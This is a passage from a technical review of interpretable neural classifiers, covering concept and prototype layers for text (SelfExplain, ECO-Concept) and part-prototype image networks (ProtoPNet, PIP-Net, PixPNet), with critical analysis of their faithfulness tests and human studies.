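| TREC-50 | Questions, fifty types | 82.8 | 83.0 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| SUBJ | Sentences, subjective or objective | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 96.3 |

Accuracy rose in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the differences were tiny. The one fall, on TREC-6, was one question out of 500, and the 0.1-point gain on SUBJ was one sentence out of 1,000. On SST-2, XLNet's accuracy rose to 94.3% with only the local layer added and to 94.0% with only the global layer, while RoBERTa's accuracy did not change with either layer alone.

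*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* later compared SelfExplain with plain RoBERTa on seven other datasets. SelfExplain's accuracy was 0.1 points higher on one and 0.1 to 1.6 points lower on the other six. The layers therefore seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, and the improvements in the original paper may not carry over to other tasks.

The added computation is also small. With five retrieved phrases, training slowed from 2.74 to 2.50 steps per second and used 3% more memory. With 1,000 phrases, it ran at 2.20 steps per second and used 7% more. The system also needs the parser and must periodically rebuild the index of stored phrases as their vectors change.

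### What the relevance score measures

The direct way to find the label probabilities without a phrase is to delete the phrase and run the encoder again, which takes an extra run for every phrase. SelfExplain needs only one run, but its subtraction isn't equivalent to deletion. The encoder mixes information between words, so a phrase's vector contains context from the whole sentence, and the vectors for other words still contain information about any phrase the local layer subtracts. The phrases also overlap, so subtracting "very charming" doesn't change the longer phrase that contains it.

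The local loss can also undermine the relevance scores. Removing a decisive phrase should lower the probability of the correct label, but the loss falls as the weighted sum of the s_j gives that label a higher probability. A local layer that minimised this loss completely would give the correct label a probability of 1 whichever phrase was removed. With l_Y at 0.95, every relevance score would then be −0.05, leaving no basis for ranking the phrases.

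Less extreme solutions can even reverse the ranking. When Rajagopal and colleagues changed the sample review to "it's a charming and often affecting journey of people", the top phrase became "of people", ahead of "charming and often affecting". An invented calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the output head gives the sentence a logit for "positive" that is 3 higher than its logit for "negative", which makes the probability of "positive" 0.95. Now compare two possible local layers, ignoring the offsets b:

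- Layer A uses the output head's weights with the opposite sign, so it subtracts a phrase's evidence from the sentence's. The praise has evidence worth 2 and "of people" has 0.5, which leaves 1 and 2.5.
- Layer B relies on evidence that appears in the phrase vectors but not in the sentence vector. The praise has evidence worth 4 and "of people" has 1.

| | s_j for "charming and often affecting" | Relevance | s_j for "of people" | Relevance |
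|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Layer B | 0.98 | −0.03 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

Layer A behaves as Rajagopal and colleagues intend. Layer B measures how well each phrase predicts the label, so the most predictive phrase gets the lowest relevance score. Both layers predict "positive", but with equal weights on the two phrases, layer B has the lower loss because its average probability is 0.86, compared with 0.83 for layer A. Training therefore does not favor the layer whose relevance scores match their stated interpretation.

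The trained network doesn't usually seem to reverse its rankings. Its top phrases include "very bad", "too long" and "like idiots", which are sensible reasons for a negative label, but also "for days", "the director" and "my wife". Readers can't tell from the score whether a phrase like these last three mattered to the classifier or ranked high because of how the local layer happened to learn its task.

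INSPECT, a system for finding the key phrases in a document, has the same problem. In *Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction via Interpretable Neural Networks*, Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues (2022) kept SelfExplain's local layer, dropped the global one and scored only noun phrases. They state that a phrase is less important the closer its label probabilities are to those of the full text. But they also train the phrases' combined probabilities towards the document's correct topics, which pushes those probabilities closer to a good prediction from the full text.

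INSPECT's scores still seem to pick out phrases that people consider important. Joshi and colleagues trained it to predict topics, selected every phrase with a positive score and compared the selection with phrases marked by people. INSPECT had the best average of exact and partial matches on three of four datasets. On one of these, a set of scientific abstracts, it scored 0.432, compared with 0.419 for the best competitor. Restricting the candidates to noun phrases may account for some of this success, and the results don't show that the topic classifier relied on the selected phrases.

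### Deleting the top phrase

A more direct test is to remove a phrase from the text and run the classifier again. Rajagopal and colleagues did this for 50 film reviews, removing the phrases that the local layer ranked highest. The classifier's accuracy fell by about 14%, compared with a 7% fall for people who labelled the same shortened reviews.

The classifier therefore depended on the deleted words to some extent. But the experiment has no comparison with randomly chosen phrases of the same length, so it doesn't show that the ranking is better than chance. The sample is also small. If the fall is seven reviews out of 50, a 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 26%.

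Some of the flipped labels are easy to understand. Cutting "Unflinchingly bleak and desperate" to "unflinch" changed the label from negative to positive. Others are harder to explain. One review calls the acting, costumes, music, cinematography and sound "all astounding". Deleting only "the acting" changed its label to negative, although the praise was still there. The classifier may have given that phrase too much weight or reacted to a sentence that now began with a comma, and the deletion test can't distinguish between these explanations.

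### Retrieved phrases that reveal the verdict

Rajagopal and colleagues also tested whether the explanations are sufficient, meaning they contain enough information to predict the label. They used FRESH, a procedure developed by Jain and colleagues that trains a second classifier on the explanations alone. The second classifier was built on BERT, an older encoder. Each explanation was limited to two phrases and 20% of the input's length.

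| What the second classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.90 |
| SelfExplain's retrieved training phrases (global layer) | 0.93 |
| SelfExplain's top input phrases (local layer) | 0.84 |
| Words with the most attention | 0.81 |
| Words chosen by gradients | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Words chosen by two other trained selectors | 0.59 to 0.74 |

The local result is modestly encouraging, since a fifth of the review or less was enough to predict the label 84% of the time. The global result is harder to interpret, because two phrases from other reviews predicted the label better than the whole review did. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the retrieved phrases help disambiguate the text.

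A simpler possibility is that the phrases reveal the network's prediction. If a network retrieved "hot" for every review it classified as positive and "cold" for every one it classified as negative, a second classifier would learn to match its accuracy from those words alone, although neither word gives a reason for the prediction. SelfExplain's phrases could easily reveal its prediction in this way, because the global layer chooses them using the sentence vector, which is trained to separate positive from negative reviews.

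This would also explain how BERT could be more accurate with the phrases than with the full text. SelfExplain labels about 95% of film reviews correctly, while BERT on its own labels 90% correctly. If the phrases convey most of SelfExplain's predictions, BERT can use them to score between the two. The comparison is rough, because the 95% comes from a different set of reviews.

The published examples fit this account better than the idea that the phrases supply reasons. One reviewer complained that a film about the Iditarod, a dog-sled race that lasts for days, felt as long as the race. For this review, the network retrieved "exploitation piece" and "heart attack", which are both unpleasant but unrelated to a film being slow. For another review, which criticized the lack of a compelling narrative, it retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed".

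Some retrieved phrases don't even match the tone of the review:

| Review | Phrases from the training data |
|---|---|
| "very bad" | "held my interest precisely", "intriguing, observant" |
| "nervous breakdowns are not entertaining" | "mesmerizing portrait" |
| "too slow, too long and too little happens" | "very moving and revelatory footnote" |
| "too much of the humor falls flat" | "infuriating" |

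Rajagopal and colleagues don't give the predicted labels for these reviews, but a classifier this accurate would almost certainly label "very bad" negative. Phrases of praise could still help a second classifier if they regularly appeared with negative predictions, because a consistent association is enough. The search may also cause the mismatches. It compares a sentence vector from the end of the encoder with word embeddings from the beginning, and two such different vectors can be close without sharing a meaning.

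The evidence on stability has a similar weakness. Adding "of people" to the review about a charming journey changed the local list but not the global list, and Rajagopal and colleagues present this as a strength of the global layer. However, the global list would also stay the same if it only encoded the verdict, since both versions of the review are favourable. The network also retrieved the same complaint about eating "a reeses without the peanut butter" for two quite different reviews, one about love and loyalty and the other about a film that "horrifies" and "fascinates".

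The retrieved phrases can still be useful. A developer who saw "mesmerizing portrait" beside a complaint might discover a fault in the network. But the paper calls the phrases "influential", and the evidence shows only that their vectors are close to the sentence's vector.

### Judgements by people

Fourteen graduate students in computer science compared SelfExplain's explanations for 50 film reviews with those of two post-hoc methods: gradient-based highlighting and influence functions, which estimate which training examples affected a prediction. SelfExplain's explanations did 32% better for adequately justifying the prediction and 29% better for understandability. They also had the highest average rating for trust.

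These results concern plausibility. The students also saw the correct and predicted labels when they judged justification and understandability. Someone who already knows the label is "positive" may accept "spell binding fun" as a justification without asking whether it describes the film being reviewed.

A smaller study tested whether explanations help people predict the classifier's label. Three judges guessed the label for 16 reviews, with and without the explanations, and performed 22% better on average with them. If this means percentage points, the explanations led to three or four more correct guesses per judge.

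The 16 reviews were divided equally between correct positive, correct negative, wrong positive and wrong negative labels, so the classifier had mislabelled half of them. A judge who understood every review and assumed that the classifier had labelled it correctly would guess only eight labels right. An explanation can improve that score just by revealing the label. For example, a judge who sees phrases of praise beside a hostile review can reasonably guess that the classifier labelled it positive. The study supports the claim that the explanations help people predict the classifier's output, but the judges could have guessed more labels correctly without learning anything about how the network produced them.

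### Later text classifiers

Several other designs make the label depend on the concepts. Antognini and Faltings (2021) introduced one of them, ConRAT, in *Rationalization through Concepts*. According to *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022), one component of ConRAT marks an excerpt of the document for each concept, and another decides which concepts are present. The final prediction combines the predictions from the selected concepts, so the excerpts the user sees are part of the calculation. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, also aim to link highlighted excerpts with a layer of concepts.

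ProtoTEx, by Das and colleagues (2022), classifies a text by its distances to learned vectors called prototypes, much as Li and colleagues' network classifies digits. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) extends the approach to texts that can have several labels at once. Its training alternates between finding prototypes without labels and training the classifier. The paper describes the result as only "semi-interpretable".

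ECO-Concept, the system in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, learns 20 concepts that compete for the words of a text. Each concept m has an attention score A_{m,l} for each word l. The network adds up a concept's scores over all the words and gives only these totals to the output head:

t_m = Σ_l A_{m,l}

ŷ = W t

Removing a concept's total therefore changes each logit by exactly that total times the concept's weight for that logit. There is no such guarantee for SelfExplain's relevance score. ECO-Concept matched or slightly beat RoBERTa's accuracy on all seven datasets, so restricting the output head to 20 numbers did not measurably reduce accuracy on these tasks.

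Those numbers are not always meaningful. A language model found a clear meaning for 60% to 85% of ECO-Concept's concepts, depending on the dataset, but for only 20% to 45% of ProtoTEx's. Training is meant to suppress the meaningless concepts. People also found ECO-Concept's concepts more coherent. When asked to pick the odd one out of four examples, they were right 70% to 90% of the time with ECO-Concept and 35% to 75% with ProtoTEx, compared with 25% for guessing.

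The same study shows that explanations can help people without increasing their trust. On beer reviews, people predicted the classifier's output correctly 80.8% of the time without explanations and 95.0% of the time with ProtoTEx's, but their average confidence fell from 4.52 to 4.28. With ECO-Concept's explanations, they were correct 98.3% of the time, but their confidence was still slightly lower than without any explanation. These tests excluded SelfExplain because its concepts are individual phrases, with no wider meaning to summarise.

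A recent design attaches concept layers at several depths of the encoder. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, convert the word vectors at selected layers into a small number of concept values and combine these into a summary for each layer. The output head receives only the summaries. The contribution of concept j at layer ℓ to label k is

support = a_{k,ℓ} × c_{ℓ,j} × w_{k,j}

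where c is the concept's value, w is its weight for the label and a is the attention that the label gives to the layer. With a = 0.5, c = 0.8 and w = 2, the support is 0.8.

This score is part of the logit, but removing the concept may not change the logit by exactly this amount. The attention a depends on the concept values, so setting one value to zero can also change the label's attention weight on each layer.

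Ranjbar and colleagues add the control that SelfExplain's deletion test lacks. They compare how far the label's probability falls when they remove the concepts with the most support and when they remove the same number at random. But removing the largest positive terms from a sum will normally lower it more than removing random ones, so part of the difference follows from the formula, as it did in SENN's faithfulness test. Ranjbar and colleagues say the test does not show that each concept has a clear meaning or that the concepts fully account for the prediction.

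Restricting the output head cost more accuracy here than it did for ECO-Concept. On GoEmotions, a set of short texts with 28 emotion labels, Ranjbar and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the labels so that rare emotions count as much as common ones:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa without concepts | 0.523 |
| Encoder and concepts trained together | 0.459 |
| Encoder trained on emotions first, then frozen | 0.509 |
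| General-purpose encoder, frozen | 0.380 |

Versions with the same kind of adapter but without the losses that organise the concepts scored 0.451 and 0.463, so the drop in performance seems to come from the adapters and not from making the concepts distinct. With a frozen encoder, the concept layer does well if the encoder has already learned to recognise emotions and poorly otherwise, which suggests that much of the classification happens before the concept layer.

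Two other projects from 2026 use prototypes inside language models, which predict the next word instead of a single label. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder's attention mechanism with prototypes, which are learned vectors that gather information from the preceding text. Some of them come to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman". These prototypes help build the model's internal vectors, whereas SelfExplain adds its layers after the encoder.

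In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), each prototype p_i has a fixed effect W p_i on the logits of all possible next words. Its contribution at position t is a_{t,i} W p_i, where a_{t,i} measures how active the prototype is. Researchers can therefore see which words a prototype favours, find the training contexts that activate it and test its effect by switching it off. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, names each prototype based mainly on the words it favours and the contexts that activate it most. The paper treats these names as summaries of surface behaviour.

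## Comparing parts of an image with stored training patches

Unlike SelfExplain, ProtoPNet uses its comparisons with training data to determine the label. The network, introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), classifies an image solely by how closely its parts match patches of training images. To explain why it labelled a bird "clay-coloured sparrow", it shows the bird's head and wing bars next to the sparrow heads and wing bars they matched. Chen and colleagues liken this to how radiologists compare a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours.

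### From an image to a vote

The encoder is an ordinary convolutional network that turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a feature map, a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each of the 49 vectors contains 128, 256 or 512 numbers and is meant to describe the part of the photograph at its position in the grid. A prototype is a vector of the same length. The network has ten prototypes for each class, or 2,000 for 200 bird species.

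The prototype layer measures the squared distance between each prototype p_j and each vector z in the grid, and converts it into a similarity:

s(z, p_j) = log[(‖z − p_j‖² + 1) / (‖z − p_j‖² + ε)]

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. Only very close matches score highly. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a perfect match gives 9.21.

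For each prototype, the layer keeps the highest of the 49 similarities:

g_j = max_z s(z, p_j)

This number says how strongly the part appears somewhere in the image. It doesn't record where the part is or whether it appears more than once. The output head then adds up the similarities, using a fixed weight w_{k,j} for each prototype j and class k:

v_k = Σ_j w_{k,j} g_j

Chen and colleagues illustrate the vote with a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. These are the points for that species and for the red-cockaded woodpecker:

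| Class | Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| | Third prototype | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| | All others | | | 15.807 |
| | **Total** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded | First prototype | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| | Second prototype | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | Third prototype | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
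| | All others | | | 9.924 |
| | **Total** | | | **16.886** |

The totals are logits. The red-bellied woodpecker leads by 15.85, so softmax makes it about 7.6 million times as probable as the other species. The points serve as relevance scores. Without the head prototype, for example, the winning total would be 25.067, which is still well ahead. ProtoPNet uses the same weights for every image, so it has no equivalent of SENN's relevance network, which could do the classifying in a way users can't see. However, the three prototypes in the table account for only about half of the winning total, so a user who sees only those gets a partial explanation.

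### Training and projection

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes while the output head stays fixed, with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The loss combines the usual classification error with two further terms:

L = CrossEntropy + λ_1 Clst + λ_2 Sep

Clst = (1/n) Σ_i min_{j in own class} min_z ‖z − p_j‖²

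Sep = −(1/n) Σ_i min_{j in other classes} min_z ‖z − p_j‖²

The clustering term, Clst, is the average squared distance between a training image's closest patch and the nearest prototype of its own class. The separation term, Sep, is the same average for prototypes of other classes, with a minus sign. If a sparrow photograph's closest match with a sparrow prototype is at a squared distance of 0.2, and its closest match with any other species is at 0.5, it contributes 0.2 to Clst and −0.5 to Sep. Training lowers the loss by shrinking the first distance and widening the second. People label only the species in each image, not parts such as heads or wings.

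The second stage is projection. It replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from any training image of the same class:

p_j ← the vector z, among all patches of training images of class k, that minimises ‖z − p_j‖

Before projection, a prototype is a free vector that may not correspond to anything in a photograph. Chen and colleagues report that decoders like the one in Li and colleagues' digit network fail to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. After projection, the prototype is identical to the encoder's vector for one patch of one training image. The similarity score used in the vote then compares two real patches, so the "that" in "this looks like that" is part of an actual training example. This doesn't make the example influential in the strict sense, because training without it might produce a nearly identical prototype.

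The prototype and the patch stay identical only until the encoder changes. *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which applies the design to recordings of brain activity, points out that the original training projected the prototypes only after 10, 20 and 30 passes through the data and let them move freely in between. The last projection must therefore come after the last change to the encoder.

The third stage refits only the output head. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to from −0.5 towards zero. This discourages reasoning by elimination, in which the network assigns a bird to one species because the bird lacks the parts of another.

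Projection can cost accuracy, because moving a prototype changes its similarity to every image. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If the prototypes move only a short way, the correct class's logit falls by at most

Δ = m log[(1 + δ)(2 − δ)]

where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. The logits of other classes rise by at most the same amount, so the label can't change if the correct class leads by at least 2Δ. But the guarantee is weak. With ten prototypes per class, 2Δ lies between 13.9 and 16.2 for every permitted δ, even when the prototypes hardly move. A lead as large as the woodpecker's would be enough for some values of δ and too small for others. The proof also assumes a weight of 0 between a prototype and other classes, not the −0.5 used in the first stage.

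Some measurements are more reassuring. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021) introduces ProtoPool, a descendant of ProtoPNet whose classes share a pool of about 200 prototypes. Projection changed its accuracy by between −0.5 and +0.3 percentage points on birds and by +0.2 and +0.5 points on cars. But *ProtoSolo* (2025) reports that both ProtoPNet and its own design were more accurate without projection. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) list several later designs that skip projection, usually to improve accuracy. They object that it is then unclear what a prototype means.

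### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, after cropping each photograph to the bird. They compared six encoders with and without the prototype layer:

| Encoder | Accuracy with prototypes | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
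| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototypes improved accuracy with the two VGG encoders and reduced it with the other four, by up to 3.5 points. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a user would then have 30 prototypes per species to inspect. Accuracy was considerably lower without cropping. On full photographs, three single networks scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, and their combination scored 80.8%. On a set of 196 car models, single networks came within 3 points of their counterparts without prototypes, and a combination of three reached 91.4%.

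These figures may be slightly too high. According to an appendix to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, the public code for ProtoPNet had no validation set, the separate data that researchers normally use to make decisions during training. Instead, accuracy on the test set influenced when training stopped, and later designs inherited this practice.

### Patches that only the network finds similar

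The vote is easy to follow if the patches that the network scores as similar also look alike to its users. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that a network can give high similarity scores to patches that look different to people and low scores to patches that look alike.

In their first experiment, they looked for patches that the network scores as similar but people do not see as similar. They took a correctly classified bird photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They searched for pixel changes that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the belly. No pixel could change by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, so the altered photograph looked the same to a person. In the published examples, the network still predicted the right species, but the head prototype now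 matched the belly, with a higher similarity than before.

To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues attacked the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs and counted the attack as successful if at least one of them moved. It succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on attacked images cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also cut accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

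The explanation is still faithful in one sense, because the belly's vector is close to the prototype and the similarity counts towards the label. But the user's reading of the prototype as "head" is wrong. Ordinary photographs don't contain such carefully designed noise, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often this reading fails in normal use.

In the second experiment, which is closer to everyday conditions, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all training photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files. This could happen by accident if a dataset combined pictures from different sources. They then tested the network on photographs with the same species compressed and on the originals. As a remedy, they also trained networks on photographs compressed at random, regardless of species.

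| Encoder | Same compression as in training | Original photographs | Original photographs, after training with random compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression that people can barely see. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression from a test photograph, its similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, and other prototypes matched it better. Yet the explanation for a compressed photograph shows only two pieces of plumage that look alike, so a user would conclude that the plumage decided the label. Random compression restored most of the accuracy and made the similarities steadier, but didn't fully remove the problem. This remedy also works only if the developers know which irrelevant trace to vary.

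Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net* (2023), attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which rewards a network for putting images of the same class near the same prototypes whether or not their parts look alike. In their example, two cartoon children are happy if the scene contains a sun or a dog. A network that learns to recognise the happy scenes could use one prototype for both the sun and the dog because both indicate the same class, whereas a person would expect two prototypes.

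PIP-Net, their alternative, first learns its prototypes without class labels. It takes two altered versions of each image that a person would still consider similar, and learns to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. At each position in the grid, a softmax turns the encoder's output into a set of probabilities, one per prototype. If z′ and z″ are these probabilities for the two versions of a patch, the alignment loss is

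L_A = −(average over positions) log(z′ · z″)

Suppose there are two prototypes. With z′ = (0.9, 0.1) and z″ = (0.8, 0.2), the product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If z″ were (0.1, 0.9), the product would be 0.18 and the loss 1.71. The loss reaches zero only when both versions belong entirely to the same prototype. A network could reach zero by assigning every patch in every image to one prototype, so a second loss requires each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of training images.

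PIP-Net then learns the classes through an output head with no negative weights. More than 99% of the possible connections between prototypes and classes can be zero, so an explanation may need only a few prototypes. If an image contains none of the relevant parts, every class scores close to zero and the network can give no prediction. Nauta and colleagues report that the prototypes correspond to labelled object parts, which suggests that PIP-Net narrowed the gap.

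PIP-Net's design limits this repair. The network learns to ignore only the kinds of alteration its developers chose, so it has no particular protection against compression unless they included something similar. The second stage of training also adjusts the prototypes to help with classification, which could reintroduce some mixing. Finally, each prototype is one output of the encoder rather than a stored training patch, and the patches displayed for it are training examples that activate it strongly. PIP-Net therefore lacks the exact identity between prototype and patch that projection provides.

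### Heat maps that point to one part

ProtoPNet also shows where in the photograph it found each match. It takes the 7 × 7 grid of similarities for a prototype, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest box that contains the top 5% of values. This assumes that a value in the top left of the grid reflects only the top left of the photograph.

Carmichael and colleagues checked this assumption by calculating the receptive field of each vector, which is the set of pixels that can affect it. In most of the encoders that researchers had used for these networks, the average receptive field covered the entire image, and the smallest covered about 70% of it. A box around a bird's head may therefore illustrate a similarity that also depends on the feet, the branch and the sky. The head could still have the most influence on the similarity, because a receptive field does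 not show how much each pixel matters. But the box is not evidence of that, because its position depends on the grid and the enlargement, not on the pixels' measured effects.

Their repair, PixPNet, uses only the earlier layers of an encoder, whose vectors depend on smaller regions. It also draws heat maps from the exact receptive field of each vector. To test the maps, Carmichael and colleagues started with an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels in the order that the map ranked them. A good map should restore the prototype's original similarity after only a few pixels. These are the results on full bird photographs:

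| Encoder | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed with PixPNet's map | Pixels needed with the original map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, shortened | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG16 | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG19 | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |
| ResNeXt, shortened | 100% | 81.8% | not given | not given |

The new maps identify the relevant pixels much better than the old ones, especially in the network with the smallest receptive field. That network is also the least accurate, 6.5 points below ResNeXt. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly localises to object parts. This can't apply to its most accurate version, whose vectors can depend on the whole image, and even a receptive field of 52.5% covers far more than a part such as a beak.

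PixPNet also drops the weights and scores each class by adding up its ten similarities. Its full explanation for one class consists of ten numbers, whereas ProtoPNet's consists of 4,000 (2,000 similarities and 2,000 weights).

Another repair, prototypical relevance propagation, keeps the deep encoder and traces each similarity back through its layers to the pixels. In one of Carmichael and colleagues' tests, it needed 25.4% of the pixels, compared with 4.1% for PixPNet's map and 96.8% for the original. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) found the method's maps more precise but not always easier to understand. For one species of duck, the method highlighted the beak, although the prototype's box showed the back of the head.

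Newer designs often replace the convolutional encoder with a transformer, which divides the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others. This has improved accuracy. Two early examples, ProtoPFormer and ViT-Net, scored about 85% on full bird photographs in Carmichael and colleagues' comparison, but both have receptive fields of 100% and skip projection. ProtoViT, which Ma, Donnelly and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits each prototype into smaller sub-prototypes that can fit a part more closely than a fixed rectangle, and discards irrelevant ones. This makes the displayed region more specific, but a transformer's vector for a small patch can still contain information from anywhere in the image.

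### What people make of the prototypes

Most papers on these networks support their claims about interpretability with a few well-chosen pictures. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and its successor ProtoTree, which checks for prototypes one after another in a decision tree. For each study, they recruited 50 people online and showed them bird photographs without the species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

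In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was right. With photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The figure was 33.8% with ProtoTree's explanations and 71.2% with GradCAM, a post-hoc method that draws a heat map for an ordinary network. The built-in explanations were therefore less useful for this task than the post-hoc one, but the displays differed too much for the comparison to show why.

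Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant. These results support Hoffmann and colleagues' finding using images that had not been deliberately manipulated.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise these studies' methods. People interpret the points on a rating scale differently, so fine-grained ratings are unreliable. The rectangular boxes often include areas the network's heat map doesn't highlight. HIVE also hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, so participants didn't see the information the network uses to classify an image. Kim and colleagues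 had simplified the display because their pilot studies suggested the full version was too complicated.

In their own study, Davoodi and colleagues outlined the most active region precisely and asked for simple choices instead of ratings. They tested six prototype networks on birds, cars, and cats and dogs. The table shows how often participants found a prototype clear, how often they found a matched patch similar to its prototype, and how often they could guess the network's prediction from its explanation:

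| Network | Clear prototypes | Similar matches | Predictions guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |

Even with better displays and simpler questions, participants rejected more than half of the matches for every network, so the criticism of HIVE's method doesn't fully account for the poor matches. TesNet, which forces the prototypes within a class to differ from one another, produced much clearer prototypes than ProtoPNet but hardly better matches. Deformable ProtoPNet, which lets the pieces of a prototype shift to fit a bird's pose, did worse than ProtoPNet on all three measures.

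The high figures in the last column show that people can tell which class most of the active prototypes belong to, but not that they understand why a patch matched. Participants saw the ten most active prototypes, each with a confidence level and a number for its class, and the instructions told them to look at these class numbers. Someone could guess the prediction by finding the most frequent number, without looking at the pictures.

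Davoodi and colleagues also included only photographs for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's prediction. For ProtoPool on birds, the top ten reproduced only 12% of predictions, and even 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39%. A short explanation of a ProtoPool prediction therefore usually leaves out prototypes that helped decide the label. In an earlier, more favourable study by ProtoPool's developers, 40 people rated how much its prototypes stood out, giving them an average of 3.66 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for ProtoTree's. The two results are compatible because a prototype can stand out but contribute little to the prediction.

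Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found much repetition among individual prototypes. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, showed its neck. When they rotated a photograph of the grebe by 25 degrees, one of the three prototypes closest to the image was a piece of background from a photograph of another species. In a network trained on everyday objects, a prototype that showed a snowmobile's skis also matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles.

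### Problems that the field reports

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype networks, 42 of them about images. Although the team includes two developers of PIP-Net, one such network, they conclude that these networks "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice" because nothing guarantees that people will understand what the prototypes mean.

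The main complaint about prototypes is that nobody knows how to choose the best number of them. A small set is easier to inspect, but a larger one can capture more distinct parts. Sharing prototypes between classes or removing duplicates makes explanations shorter but doesn't determine how many a task requires.

Even a clear picture of a prototype doesn't show which features the network compares. A patch with a red wing could match because of its colour, shape or texture. LucidPPN, a later design, handles colour separately, but shape and texture remain mixed. Showing several example patches for each prototype only helps users guess what the patches share. Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one property of the input, such as its colour, and checking whether it still matches the prototype. They prefer this to asking a vision-language model to describe the match, because the description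 would itself be a post-hoc explanation.

The prototypes can also differ from one training run to the next, so two networks with the same design and data may produce different explanations for the same label. Each explanation could still be faithful to its own network, but a user couldn't treat either as a general fact about the species. Researchers don't agree on how to evaluate the explanations, and tests with experts on real tasks are rare because they are expensive. Training needs several stages and careful tuning, and the networks often run more slowly than ordinary ones.

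Three papers from 2026 continue work on several of these problems. PIP-Net uses training without labels to align its prototypes, and *ProtoSSL* brings such training to networks that keep projection. *ProtoQuant* aims to classify general images as well as distinguish between similar kinds of birds or cars, the main focus of earlier research. *DisParQ* looks for part concepts in vision foundation models (large general-purpose image encoders).

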